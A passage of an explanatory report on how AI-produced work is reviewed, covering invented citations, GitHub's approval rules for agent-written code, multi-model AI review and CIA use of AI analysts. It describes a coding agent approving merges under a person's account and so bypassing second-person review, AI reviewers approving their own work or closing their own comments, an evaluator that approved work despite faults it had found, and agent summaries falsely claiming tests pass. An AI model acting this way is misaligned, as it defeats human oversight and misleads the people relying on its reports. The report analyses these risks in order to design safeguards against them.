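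Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, though he has added some where the use of AI is only alleged. He does not try to count all fake citations. He also offers a citation checker, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but most entries rest on a judge's ruling rather than his software.

### Papers that three reviewers passed

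Scientific conferences come closest to a direct test of separate reviewers, because the reviewers didn't write or request the paper and gain nothing if the conference accepts it. Fortune (2026) reports that GPTZero scanned more than 4,000 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found hundreds of invented citations across at least 53 of them, a little over 1%. Each paper had been through three or more reviewers, and both the authors and the reviewers should know what language models do.

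GPTZero also found invented citations in 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another major conference, according to BetaKit's *Startup investigation reveals 50 peer-reviewed papers contained AI-hallucinated citations*. The papers hadn't yet been accepted, so some reviewers could still object.

The problem extends beyond computer science. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill report an analysis by *Nature* suggesting that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 might contain invalid references generated by AI. They describe how Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, that a dental journal had cited his work. He didn't recognise the reference, though its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. As with Crawford's books, someone who knew the named author's work, rather than a reviewer, caught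 the error.

Reviewers with no stake in a paper probably missed its invented references because they were assessing other things. A conference asks reviewers whether the idea is new and whether the experiments support it. An invented reference often sits in a list of related work, where nothing else in the paper depends on it, and an unfamiliar title isn't suspicious in a field that publishes thousands of papers a year. Having three reviewers doesn't help if all three skip the reference list, because they will all miss the same invented references. The same would happen in an office where the requester, the colleague and the head of the unit all read the text but skip the footnotes.

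Reviewers who have no stake in a paper also have little to lose if they miss its errors. If a paper is found to cite works that don't exist, people blame its authors, and the reviewers are usually anonymous. Journal reviewers in the planted-error experiments also missed most of the major errors, so the conference reviewers' failure isn't unique to AI.

### Why these cases can't give a detection rate

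These cases don't show how often reviewers catch invented sources, because they include only the errors that got past review and were later noticed. If a reviewer deletes an invented book from a draft, or if nobody ever notices it, there is no public record of the error. If journalists find bad citations in five of a firm's reports, its reviewers might have removed others from 95 more drafts or from none.

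The NeurIPS figures are a little better, because GPTZero scanned the accepted papers systematically instead of waiting for someone to complain. But the scan would have missed any papers that reviewers rejected because of their citations. An organiser could measure how often reviewers catch invented citations by scanning every submission before review and comparing the results with the reviewers' comments.

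Growth in court cases is hard to interpret for a similar reason. More people may be using AI, or opponents and judges may have learned to look for invented sources.

### Cheap to check, and seldom checked

If it takes two minutes to search for a source, which is a guess, one person could have looked up all 141 citations in Deloitte's report in under five hours. A sample would probably have been enough. With 19 invented citations among the 141, the chance that ten picked at random include at least one of them is

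$$1 - \binom{122}{10} \Big/ \binom{141}{10} \approx 0.78$$

Twenty checks would have raised the chance of finding at least one invented book to 96%, and finding one is reason enough to check everything else. Sampling works less well when inventions are rarer. In a paper with 50 references, two of them invented, ten random checks would find at least one invented reference only 36% of the time.

Few people check whether cited sources exist, partly because a footnote looks like proof that somebody has already read the source. That used to be a fair assumption, since a person who typed out a full reference normally had the book or a catalogue entry in front of them. The client also assumes that the firm checked, and the firm's reviewer assumes that whoever drafted the footnote did. The work is dull too, because nearly every search confirms that the source exists. At the rate GPTZero found at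 NeurIPS, a reviewer could check every reference in 50 papers and still have about an even chance of finding no invented sources.

The two minutes are also a best case. A reviewer can confirm a real source as soon as it appears in a search, but when nothing appears, they have to consider whether the title is slightly wrong or the document has moved. GPTZero couldn't settle this for 12 of KPMG's 45 citations, which lacked web addresses and often named only a company and a topic. A firm could greatly reduce its reviewers' work by requiring a full reference and a link for every source.

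A program can search for the title of every reference, leaving people to judge whether the source supports the claim. ICLR's organisers worked with GPTZero on checking submissions and were rejecting those that broke the rules before they reached reviewers. A program will also flag some ordinary bibliographic mistakes, so someone should look at each flagged reference before accusing anybody. References from AI systems that look up documents before answering still need this check. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems of this kind. Those systems have since changed, but Charlotin's list for April 2026 still includes cases in which lawyers had used specialised legal products.

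Software could also highlight doubtful passages for a reviewer, but this would help only if it highlighted the right ones. A tool that marked only sources it couldn't find would not have marked the KPN story, and a reviewer who trusted the tool would have had less reason to open the story and discover that the agents were human.

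## Software changes written by AI agents and who may approve them

The conference reviewers who missed invented references could each choose what to read. Software teams can be stricter, because the website that stores their code can block a change until someone other than its author approves it. GitHub, a widely used code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, has adapted its approval rule to changes written by AI agents. Since September 2026, it has also let an AI give the approval if a project's administrators allow it.

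### Why the requester's approval doesn't count

To change a project on GitHub, a programmer opens a "pull request", which shows the lines they want to add and remove. Colleagues comment on it and approve it, and someone then merges it into the project's main code. Administrators can require a set number of approvals before anyone merges. GitHub doesn't let people approve pull requests they opened.

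GitHub's Copilot agent can take a written task, change the code and open the pull request itself. For example, a developer might ask it to fix a fault on a shop's payment page in a project that requires one approval.

1. Copilot writes the fix, opens a pull request and asks the developer to review it.
2. She reads the code. She can ask Copilot for changes in a comment, or edit the code herself.
3. She approves the pull request. GitHub accepts her approval but doesn't count it towards the required number.
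4. A colleague approves it too, and the team can then merge it.

The rule matters only where a project requires approvals. If it requires none, she can merge the fix alone.

GitHub's instructions don't explain the rule, but the obvious reason is that without it, a developer could get around the ban on approving her own work by having Copilot do the work and be listed as the author. The rule in effect treats her as one of the producers. This is often accurate, because each comment she leaves starts a new session that keeps Copilot's context from the last one, and after a few rounds much of the design may be hers. The British civil service's guidance, by contrast, leaves it unclear whether an official who steers an agent counts as the analyst.

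The rule secures only a separate person, not an independent judgement or a separate interest.

It also works only if GitHub can tell an agent from a person. Pipeline Mag's *Agent Approvals Logged as the Tech Lead's* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a paper by Adam Manji, the technical lead of a start-up called Bashi AI. During a period when merges at Bashi AI needed a second person's approval, a coding agent submitted all 86 approvals that Manji's account gave to his engineers' pull requests. Of the 263 merges in that period, 71 (27%) had only an approval submitted this way. GitHub logged each of these approvals as Manji's own decision. Manji had kept no record of which approvals he had decided himself and which he had delegated, so he couldn't say afterwards how many of the changes a second person had considered.

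GitHub prevents this for its own Copilot agent but not for other companies' agents that use a person's login. To fix the problem, Bashi AI needed to give its agents their own accounts and keep them away from the settings that control approvals, since better reviewing wouldn't have been enough.

### Copilot's own approval

On 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced two changes to Copilot, which already reviewed pull requests and left comments. Each review now includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, which doesn't count towards the required number of approvals. Administrators can also let Copilot submit an approval that does count.

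Counted approvals are off by default and still in public preview, so GitHub may change how they work. Customers on the Pro, Pro+, Max, Business and Enterprise plans can use them. Administrators control them at three levels:

| Level | What administrators can choose |
|---|---|
| Enterprise (the whole company) | Keep approvals off, or let each organisation decide |
| Organisation (a group of projects) | Turn them on or off for every project, turn them on for particular projects, or let each project decide |
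| Repository (one project) | Turn them on or off, and choose which file paths Copilot may approve |

If anyone adds new code after Copilot approves a change, GitHub cancels the approval, as it would cancel a person's. Someone can then ask Copilot for a new review.

Companies often require an approval because they have promised somebody a second check, for example in a certification, a customer contract or an internal policy on separating duties. Cornelißen (2026), in *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, points out that the rule checks the number of approvals, not whether a person gave them. Copilot's approval may therefore satisfy a promise of "an approval", but probably not a promise of "a second developer". Developers shouldn't settle this among themselves, since someone else made the promise.

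Copilot also skips log files, a type of image file and the files that list which outside software packages a project uses. Attackers often target these package lists, for instance by adding a package whose name looks like a trusted one. Cornelißen found nothing in GitHub's documentation on whether Copilot would approve a pull request that changes only files it doesn't review, and suggests trying it in a test project. An administrator can prevent such approvals by leaving those files out of the paths that Copilot may approve. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026), each review since November has listed the skipped files under one heading, with the reasons. A person can use this list to see what still needs checking.

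Cornelißen also sees good uses for the feature. A bot that updates outside packages might open thirty pull requests a week, and eventually someone starts approving them without reading them. Cornelißen considers a machine review better than no real review. The feature could also help developers who work alone and have no colleague to review their changes. Cornelißen would let Copilot approve documentation, tests and translations, but not login or payment code. GitHub's documentation still advises customers to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

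The preview may conflict with the rule that a requester's approval doesn't count. In late August, GitHub (2026) extended Copilot's full review to pull requests that Copilot's own agent had written. Neither the September announcement nor GitHub's instructions for the feature exclude Copilot's approvals of those pull requests from the count. If GitHub doesn't block them another way, Copilot could write the payment fix and also give the one approval the fix needs. The developer who asked for the fix would be the only person involved, and her approval wouldn't count. Administrators should test whether Copilot can approve its own work before they turn the feature on.

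Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead lets each team set its own rules. *Claude Approvals* describes a check, now in public beta, that a team can add to its pull requests on GitHub. The team writes a policy that sets how many people must approve a change to each part of the code, and whether Claude may approve it. Billing code might need approval from two people, and test data from only one after an automated review has passed. The rules can also depend on the size of the change, who opened it, or a model's judgement of how risky it is.

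The author can count as one of the people this policy requires, so a two-person requirement needs only one other person, and a one-person requirement needs nobody else. If the policy requires zero people, a change written by a bot can merge without anyone looking at it. Claude's approval can also count as the one GitHub requires. A rule that only lets Claude approve changes doesn't start a review, so Claude can approve a change that no person or machine has reviewed, unless the team makes approval depend on a review.

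Anthropic warns customers about each of these cases. Before enforcing a new policy, a team can also run it in a mode that only shows what it would decide. That would let the team count the merges that would have had no outside reader.

### Is the requester a weaker reviewer?

GitHub's rule is based on the assumption that a requester's approval is worth less than a colleague's. The evidence for this is indirect. The most relevant comes from the Wharton experiments mentioned earlier, in which people often accepted a chatbot's wrong answers to short puzzles, a behavior Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". They ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total, and controlled whether the chatbot's answers were right without telling participants. In the first, people with the chatbot were about 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when its answers were right, and about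 15 points less accurate when they were wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback on mistakes improved their results, but wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered their accuracy.

Like requesters, those participants asked the question and then judged the answer. But nobody in the experiments judged an answer that someone else had requested, so the results can't show whether a colleague would do better. The puzzles also gave participants nothing to run, whereas a software requester can run the program and see whether the payment page works.

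On those figures, a chatbot raises people's average accuracy as long as it is right more than about 38% of the time (15 divided by 40). So a developer with a good agent benefits from relying on it while producing code, but the same habit makes her bad at catching the few changes that are wrong.

The person who asked Copilot for a change has a large advantage over a colleague reviewing it, because she knows what she wanted. If Copilot fixes the payment page by dropping support for gift cards without mentioning it, the code may be clean and pass its tests, and only someone who knows that customers still use gift cards will object. The colleague may know other things, such as that the accounts department relies on a field Copilot has renamed. It makes sense for both to read the change, with the requester comparing it with the task and the colleague looking for what it might break. GitHub's rule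 allows this, and in *Review output from Copilot* GitHub asks the requester to check the pull request thoroughly, even though her approval won't count.

A company could test fairly cheaply whether outsiders catch more faults in an agent's change than the developer who requested it. Two developers of similar experience would each ask an agent for a change, researchers would plant the same number of faults in both changes, and each developer would review both. Each would then review once as requester and once as outsider, so differences in skill would largely cancel out over enough pairs. If outsiders caught more faults, that would directly support the rule of discounting the requester's review. If requesters and outsiders caught different faults, that would be a better argument for using both reviewers than for discounting one of them.

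A requester may also have to answer for the change. Wang (2026) reports in *How the Claude Code team does code review* that the Anthropic team, which builds the company's coding agent, follows the principle "You land it, you own it", where landing a change means merging it. This gives the person who merges a reason to get the change right, but it doesn't help them notice a mistake they don't understand.

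### More code than people can read

Even a good rule about reviewers fails if they have no time to review. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep pace with programming because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. An agent can now write a thousand lines in less time than Osmani takes to read a paragraph. Teams also learned how their own systems fitted together by reading each other's changes. If they stop, they lose some of the knowledge they'd need to judge the next change.

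Separation also adds proportionally more time than it used to. Suppose a developer once spent four hours writing a change and a colleague spent 30 minutes reading it, adding an eighth to the time already spent. With an agent, the developer might spend ten minutes on the request and 30 minutes reading the result. A colleague's 30-minute reading then adds three quarters. These times are invented, but the relative increase is clear, and it explains why teams now want to drop the second reader when they didn't before.

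Checking AI output can take much longer than producing it. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a study in which the company Forescout used AI to look for weaknesses in networking software. The automated analysis took about ten hours and produced 312 distinct candidates. Testing and reviewing them took about 80 more hours, roughly 15 minutes each, and confirmed 99. Someone still had to deal with the other two thirds, which didn't lead to a confirmed weakness.

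Many teams have responded by having another AI read the changes. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reports that use of Copilot's reviews grew tenfold after their launch and that they now account for more than one in five code reviews on the site. Osmani has Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex sort a batch of incoming pull requests, then decides where to spend time.

According to Wang, once automated reviews were thorough and covered most changes, the Claude Code team began looking for the smallest amount of human review that doesn't raise the number of reverts (changes undone after the merge) or incidents (failures that affect users).

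This is a sensible goal, and better than requiring a signature that nobody trusts, but it relies on reverts and incidents, which include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. A security hole can sit in a product unnoticed for years. Serious incidents are also rare, so a team can't easily tell whether it has cut review too far. Suppose a team usually has two incidents per 1,000 changes, then has four after reducing review. Even if the true rate hadn't changed, it would see four or more by chance about one time in seven. Planting faults and checking whether review catches them would give an earlier warning.

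### Several AI reviewers on one change

An AI reviewer can find different faults each time it reads the same code, so running it several times can catch more. In a post from 30 November 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*, GitHub reports that the gains start to shrink after the third run because some bugs are hard for a given model to find however many times it runs. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of catching each of three quarters of the bugs and no chance of catching the rest. One run catches 60% on average. If each run instead had an independent 60% chance of catching every bug, three runs would catch 94% on average. With this model they catch only 74%, and more runs can't raise that above 75%.

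A different model may catch bugs that the first one misses. GitHub tested this on ReviewBench, a set of 219 proposed changes from open-source projects. With a budget of $3 per change, the best single-model arrangement caught 61.3% of critical bugs, while a mixture of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 caught 66.2%. Adding a second company's model therefore made the review more independent and cut the missed critical bugs by about an eighth without more spending, but the mixture still missed about a third of all critical bugs.

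GitHub used these results to design three levels of review:

| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Four GPT-5.6 Luna | Three GPT-6.1 Sol | Four GPT-6.1 Sol, two Claude Opus 5.5, two GPT-6 Astra |
| How Copilot combines their findings | Voting | GPT-6 Astra checks them | GPT-6.1 Sol checks them |
| Share of real issues found | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Share of findings that were real | 69% | 75% | 73% |
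| Findings per review | 1.24 | 1.14 | 2.01 |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |
| Median time | 3.8 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 12.4 minutes |

Only Max mixes models from different companies. Lite gives a team four readings by one model, so the team should expect them to share blind spots. Max costs $7.90, which would pay for less than five minutes of reading by an engineer who costs $100 an hour.

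These detection rates are probably too high. GitHub estimates how many real issues a change contains from the comments that people and other agents made on it, so an issue that everyone missed doesn't count against Copilot. AI agents also decided how serious each finding was and whether the developer had dealt with it. The columns aren't quite comparable, because GitHub tested Lite and Balanced on 1.4 million pull requests, including customers' own, but Max on 30,000 from inside GitHub and Microsoft. The table's figures work out to an average of about 1.4 known issues per change reviewed by Balanced and about 2.2 per change reviewed by Max.

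A finding also helps only if someone acts on it. Before merging, developers fixed 60% of the critical problems flagged by Lite, 70% of those flagged by Balanced and 76% of those flagged by Max. Some of the rest were false alarms.

Copilot tries to remove false alarms before anyone sees them, and its method affects how much independence remains. GitHub illustrates this with three reviewers checking a change to a shop's product catalogue. All three notice that the program keeps saved product data for the wrong length of time. Two notice that renaming a product leaves the old name in the saved copy. One wrongly warns that the shop will crash if a product is missing. A file outside the pull request already handles that case.

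| Votes needed to publish a finding | Real bugs published | False alarms published |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

Requiring two votes gives the best result here. But a reviewer is added because it may catch problems the others miss, and this rule discards any problem that only one reviewer reports. If the lone warning had been correct, the rule would have hidden it. Copies of one model may also agree because they share a mistake, so four votes from the same model are weaker evidence than two votes from different models.

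In Balanced and Max, another agent examines each finding and can open other files to check it. This agent could reject the false alarm about missing products, but would have kept the warning if the warning had been correct. This costs more, but it judges a finding by the code rather than by how many agents reported it. An office that asks three colleagues to read a report could likewise check every objection against the source, including those that only one person raised.

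### When an AI reviewer repeats the producer's mistakes

Anthropic has tried separating production from evaluation using only AI, with one Claude agent building an application and another testing it and sending back a list of faults. Anthropic reports that a single agent built a tool for making retro video games in 20 minutes for $9, but the games made with it didn't respond to the player. The full arrangement took six hours and cost $200, and the result was playable.

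That comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution, because the expensive version also had an agent that planned the work and had eighteen times as long to run. Claude was a lenient tester at first, and would find a real fault and then reason its way to approving the work anyway. The more useful finding is that Anthropic could make a separate evaluator sceptical more easily than it could make the producing agent criticise its own work. The models were older than today's, and a team should expect the evaluator to be worth its cost only on tasks that the producing agent can't reliably manage alone.

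A separate agent can still be biased. Experiments have found that language models tend to rate their own output higher than comparable output from other sources. This could matter even in Max, where GPT-6.1 Sol decides which findings to keep from copies of itself and from two other models. Using a different model as the judge would remove that conflict, though it might have biases of its own.

A false claim can also easily sway a judging agent that reads it before reaching a verdict, even when the agent could inspect the evidence and see that the claim is wrong. Pull requests carry this risk because the producing agent usually writes a summary of what it did and may add that all the tests pass. A team could use a commit-first design here too, in which the reviewing agent reads the original task and the code and records its findings before it opens the summary.

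Running the code helps more than rereading it. GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) reports that since September Copilot has been able to build the program, run its tests and write small scripts to check how it behaves. A crash is evidence that doesn't depend on either model's judgment. But if the agent that wrote the code also wrote the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. An agent that wrongly assumes the shop charges tax on gift cards will write code that charges it and a test that expects it, and the reviewer will see the test pass. Tests that a person wrote from the original requirement before the agent started would catch this.

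The same update lets Copilot close its own comments when it decides that a later change has dealt with them. Developers can already ask Copilot's agent to fix problems found by Copilot's reviewer. One product can therefore raise a problem, fix it and declare the fix adequate. A developer who looks only at open comments won't see any of this. This saves a lot of tedious work on small faults, but a person should read the fix for a serious one.

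Whoever controls a reviewer's instructions can also weaken its independence. Teams can give Copilot written guidance on what to look for, and Copilot reads it from the version of the project that contains the proposed change. GitHub presents this as a convenient way to try out new guidance before merging it, but it also lets the author of a change, whether a person or an agent, alter what the reviewer looks for in the same pull request. An agent might do this unintentionally while tidying up the files. Claude Approvals reads its policy from the project's main version, so a pull request can't loosen the policy that applies to it. A team that lets Copilot's approvals count should at least exclude the guidance files from the paths Copilot may approve, so that a person has to review any change to them.

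## Intelligence analysis written by AI

An intelligence agency that predicts what a foreign government will do may wait years to learn whether it was right, or never learn, whereas a software team can run a program to see whether it works. Intelligence agencies therefore depend heavily on careful human review of their analysis before officials act on it. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, revealed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

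### What the CIA has announced

At an event on AI and intelligence held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), Ellis said the CIA would give its analysts AI "coworkers", according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. These will help draft key judgments (an assessment's main conclusions), edit for clarity and compare drafts with the agency's standards, though Ellis said the AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". He expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that the coworkers should be in all the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

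Accounts differ on whether people helped produce the first AI report. Semafor describes it as written without human involvement, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which summarises a Politico story, calls it fully autonomous. But SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host's account, calls it "AI-assisted", which could mean that a person did much of the work. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution Scaling the CIA's AI Frontier* (2026) links the report to the Directorate of Operations, which runs the CIA's spies, but this is weak evidence because it is a single enthusiastic blog post by someone who heard the speech. If the link is right, the report may have passed on what a source told an officer without assessing what it meant.

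The CIA hasn't made public what the report was about, which model wrote it, or how anyone reviewed it. It also hasn't published how many errors its AI coworkers make or how many of those errors analysts catch. We therefore can't judge from the report whether AI writes reliable assessments or whether people can check them. Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* notes that humans would stay "looped into the process", which could mean anything from rechecking every source to clicking a button to approve the output. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, was no more specific in June, when he promised in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026) to take "smart risks" with AI while leaving the important choices to people.

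As Ellis describes it, the same coworker could draft a judgment and then check the draft against the standards. That check wouldn't be separate in any useful sense, because the coworker would tend to repeat its mistakes. It could also write drafts to suit its own checklist, for example by adding a weak alternative explanation because the standards require one. A manager who sees that the draft passed may read it less carefully.

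Ellis also wants the CIA to buy AI from several companies, so that no single company can restrict how the agency uses it. Having several suppliers would also let one company's model check another's drafts. This should catch some errors that a second copy of the same model would miss, as it does when AI reviews software.

### How agencies review assessments that people write

These standards are mostly those of Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which applies to all American intelligence agencies. Its current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. Congress required such standards in 2004, after a faulty estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. ODNI introduced them in 2007 and last reapproved them in June 2023, according to its *IC Analytic Standards*.

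Analysis has to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also has to meet nine "tradecraft" standards. For example, analysts must describe how good their sources are, separate information from their own assumptions, consider plausible alternatives, and explain any change from earlier judgments. When they express a probability in words, they must use fixed terms. This is one of the two permitted sets:

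| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Before an agency publishes an assessment, the analyst's managers normally review it and analysts in other offices comment on it. ICD 203 makes the head of each agency responsible for meeting its standards, but it doesn't require a separate person to check each assessment, or ask reviewers to form their own view before reading the draft. The manager reviewing an assessment may also have commissioned it and need it by a deadline.

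Alternative analysis comes closer to an independent judgement. A colleague may argue against the main conclusion, or a separate team may work out how an adversary would see the situation. This works best if they start from the evidence rather than the draft.

Each agency must also run a programme that evaluates its analysis against the standards, and ODNI reviews work on selected regions or subjects across all the agencies. The findings go into training and reports to Congress. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, asks whether different raters using ODNI's method would agree and whether their scores measure good analysis. Analysts who suspect political interference can take their concerns to an ombuds, a senior official who handles complaints confidentially and holds no other post in ODNI.

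A reviewer can judge from the text and its sources whether an analysis meets most of the tradecraft standards, but usually can't judge whether it is accurate. A human analyst who sets out three alternatives has probably spent some time thinking about them. An AI can write three in seconds, so their presence is weaker evidence of careful thought.

*Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) shows how an AI could break the rule to separate information from interpretation. Suppose a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and then stopped. If the AI writes that the suspect drove "evasively", it has turned three observations into a conclusion about intent. McMahon would require the AI to list the observations separately and cite both the original report and a source for the idea that such driving suggests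 an attempt to avoid surveillance. If a later report shows that someone else was driving, the AI should revise its conclusion. McMahon wants ICD 203 updated to make clear that the human analyst remains responsible for all of these steps.

### Why feedback is hard to get

Under ICD 203, clear wording lets people assess accuracy "when all necessary information is available". That information may take decades to emerge, because foreign governments keep their records secret. If an analyst concludes that a president fears a coup, later events may never show whether that was true.

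Acting on an assessment can also change the outcome. Suppose analysts say an attack is likely, diplomats warn the government planning it, and no attack follows. The analysts may have been wrong, or the warning may have prevented the attack. An agency that counted every failed prediction as an error would penalise some of its most useful predictions.

Managers who review intelligence assessments may also never learn that one they approved was weak, whereas a bank's validators eventually see which borrowers default. An agency can still test reviewers by planting faulty citations in drafts. Testing them with faulty judgements is harder, because experts may disagree about which judgements are faulty.

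### Where the human judgement should come

One objection to reviewing finished drafts is that the AI has already influenced the analyst by then. Suppose an analyst asks an AI what could explain a build-up of troops, and it offers three explanations. She chooses one, gathers evidence and writes a well-supported assessment. Her manager sees only the assessment and may find nothing wrong with it, even though the AI's answer determined which explanations she chose from. Analysts across an agency may also drift towards the same conventional explanations if they all use the same model, and junior analysts may learn less if they consult it instead of arguing with their mentors.

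In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, an analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, makes a similar argument about digital systems in general. Edmondson thinks platforms that reward speed and easy reading can gradually make it harder to understand a subject deeply, and that the damage rarely appears as an immediate error.

This objection seems right about when the influence happens, but people were framing questions badly long before AI, as the Iraq estimate showed. An AI might also suggest an explanation that a tired analyst would have missed. Nobody has published a comparison of how often each happens in intelligence work. As a simple precaution, analysts can write down their own explanations before asking the AI for any, and keep their prompts so that a reviewer can see how the question developed.

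*After the Intelligence Cycle*, published by The Cipher Brief in July 2026, proposes recording human judgements throughout the work. AI would collect reports, sort them and flag those that might matter. Analysts would decide how reliable each source is, how much weight to give it and what it implies. The system would store each decision as the analyst made it, without later revision, and score it once the outcome was known. Customers could query the latest judgements at any time instead of waiting for a report.

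The proposal keeps judgement with people because a model's account of its own reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. This is a good reason not to use that account as an audit trail. But people's explanations of their own decisions can also be unreliable, so a log is a better record of what an analyst decided than of why they decided it.

The practitioners behind the proposal are building this kind of intelligence team, so they have an interest in its success. They acknowledge that recording judgements doesn't in itself make analysts more accurate, and that they don't yet have a long track record. They go too far in claiming that accuracy becomes measurable for the first time in history, since researchers have scored forecasts for decades. AI may instead change how many judgements an agency can record.

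Another opinion piece in The Cipher Brief proposes using AI to test competing hypotheses. Analysts have long done this by listing possible explanations and checking each piece of evidence against all of them. Evidence that fits every explanation is of little use, however much of it there is. With five explanations and 400 reports, an analyst would have to make 2,000 comparisons, which few people have time for but an AI could do quickly. The piece also argues that the standards should cover the data an AI used, the prompts and the choice of model.

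This puts AI in the evaluator's role, where it might do a lot of good, but it can only test the explanations on the list. If the model that drafted the assessment also wrote the list, both may omit the right explanation. It would be better for analysts to write the list and a different model to do the comparisons.

### One assessment reviewed in two ways

Suppose officials want to know whether a country will attack its neighbour within 60 days. An AI agent finds 400 reports, uses 40 of them and drafts six pages. It concludes that the troops on the border are there for an exercise. The draft has six faults:

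- The summary calls an attack "very unlikely", which means 5–20%, but the body puts the chance at 30%.
- Two newspaper articles cited as separate confirmation of the exercise both repeat one statement from the defence ministry.
- A satellite report describes a new field hospital, which the draft calls "a routine medical drill".
- The draft considers an exercise and a full invasion, but not the seizure of a single border town.
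- The agent discarded a report that blood supplies were moving to the border.
- The agent tends to underestimate the chance of military action.

In a finished-report review, a manager reads the six pages and opens some of the sources. In a judgement-by-judgement review, an analyst sees each of the 40 reports beside the agent's interpretation of it. The analyst records how reliable and important each report is, and also records a probability for the attack.

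| Fault | Finished-report review | Judgement-by-judgement review |
|---|---|---|
| Summary and body disagree | Likely to expose it | May miss it, because nobody has to read the whole draft |
| Two articles share one source | Exposes it only if the manager opens both | Likely to expose it if the analyst traces each source |
| Field hospital called a drill | Exposes it only if the manager opens the report | Likely to expose it |
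| Third explanation missing | Exposes it if the manager thinks of it | Exposes it only if the analyst must list explanations |
| Blood-supply report discarded | Unlikely to expose it | Exposes it only if the analyst also checks discarded reports |
| Chances generally too low | Can't expose it from one draft | Can expose it after many outcomes, if the log includes the agent's estimates |

The two reviews mostly catch different faults, so an important assessment should have both. At half a minute per report, recording judgements on the 40 reports would take 20 minutes, and adding the 360 discarded ones would take another three hours. Judging only a random sample of the discarded reports would take less time but could easily miss the one about blood supplies. The agency might do better to have a second analyst search for evidence of an attack without seeing what the agent found.

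Recording a judgement doesn't make it independent. In the Cipher Brief proposal, analysts accept or challenge items that the system has already flagged. An analyst with hundreds of flags may accept most of them without much thought, and the log will record each one as a human judgement. To find out whether analysts are adding anything, an agency could use a commit-first design for some judgements, in which analysts record their own view before seeing the system's.

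### Scoring judgements after the event

The Cipher Brief proposal suggests Brier scores, which measure how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

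Suppose the analyst in the example recorded four probabilities before seeing the agent's, and the attack then took place:

| Event | Analyst | AI | Happened? | Analyst's score | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country calls up reserves | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Exercise ends on schedule | 40% | 80% | No | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Country evacuates its embassy | 60% | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.16 |
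| Country attacks | 50% | 30% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.165** | **0.325** |

The analyst did better than the AI, mostly because the AI was too sure that the exercise would end on time. The agency could then look up which sources the AI had relied on for that forecast and find the two articles that repeated the ministry's statement. Someone who read only the finished report might never have questioned those articles.

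An analyst gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 30% chance and says so, her expected score is 0.21. If she says 10% to sound decisive, or 50% to be safe, it worsens to 0.25. But she has to give a number. If she writes only "unlikely", which covers everything from 20% to 45%, and the event happens, her score could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.64.

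Four forecasts about one crisis are weak evidence of who is better in general, because the same surprise affects all of them. Even a longer record can mislead. If an analyst gives 30 unrelated events a 20% chance each and nine happen, rather than the expected six, she may be underestimating such events. But a perfectly calibrated analyst would see nine or more about one time in eight.

Scoring also favours questions with quick, public answers. An analyst can earn an excellent score by forecasting that dozens of stable governments will survive the month, so agencies should compare analysts only on questions they have all answered. The judgement that a president fears a coup may matter more to officials than any of these forecasts but may never be scored, so an agency still needs people to review the reasoning behind such judgements.

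### The CIA's 2026 retractions

When nobody can score a judgement, people may disagree about whether it was biased, and the choice of reviewer matters more. The CIA (2026) announced in February 2026 that Ratcliffe had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 intelligence products. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, which sits outside the intelligence agencies, had selected them after reviewing hundreds of CIA reports from the past decade. An internal review led by Ellis agreed with the board. The episode concerned past analysis, not the new AI coworkers.

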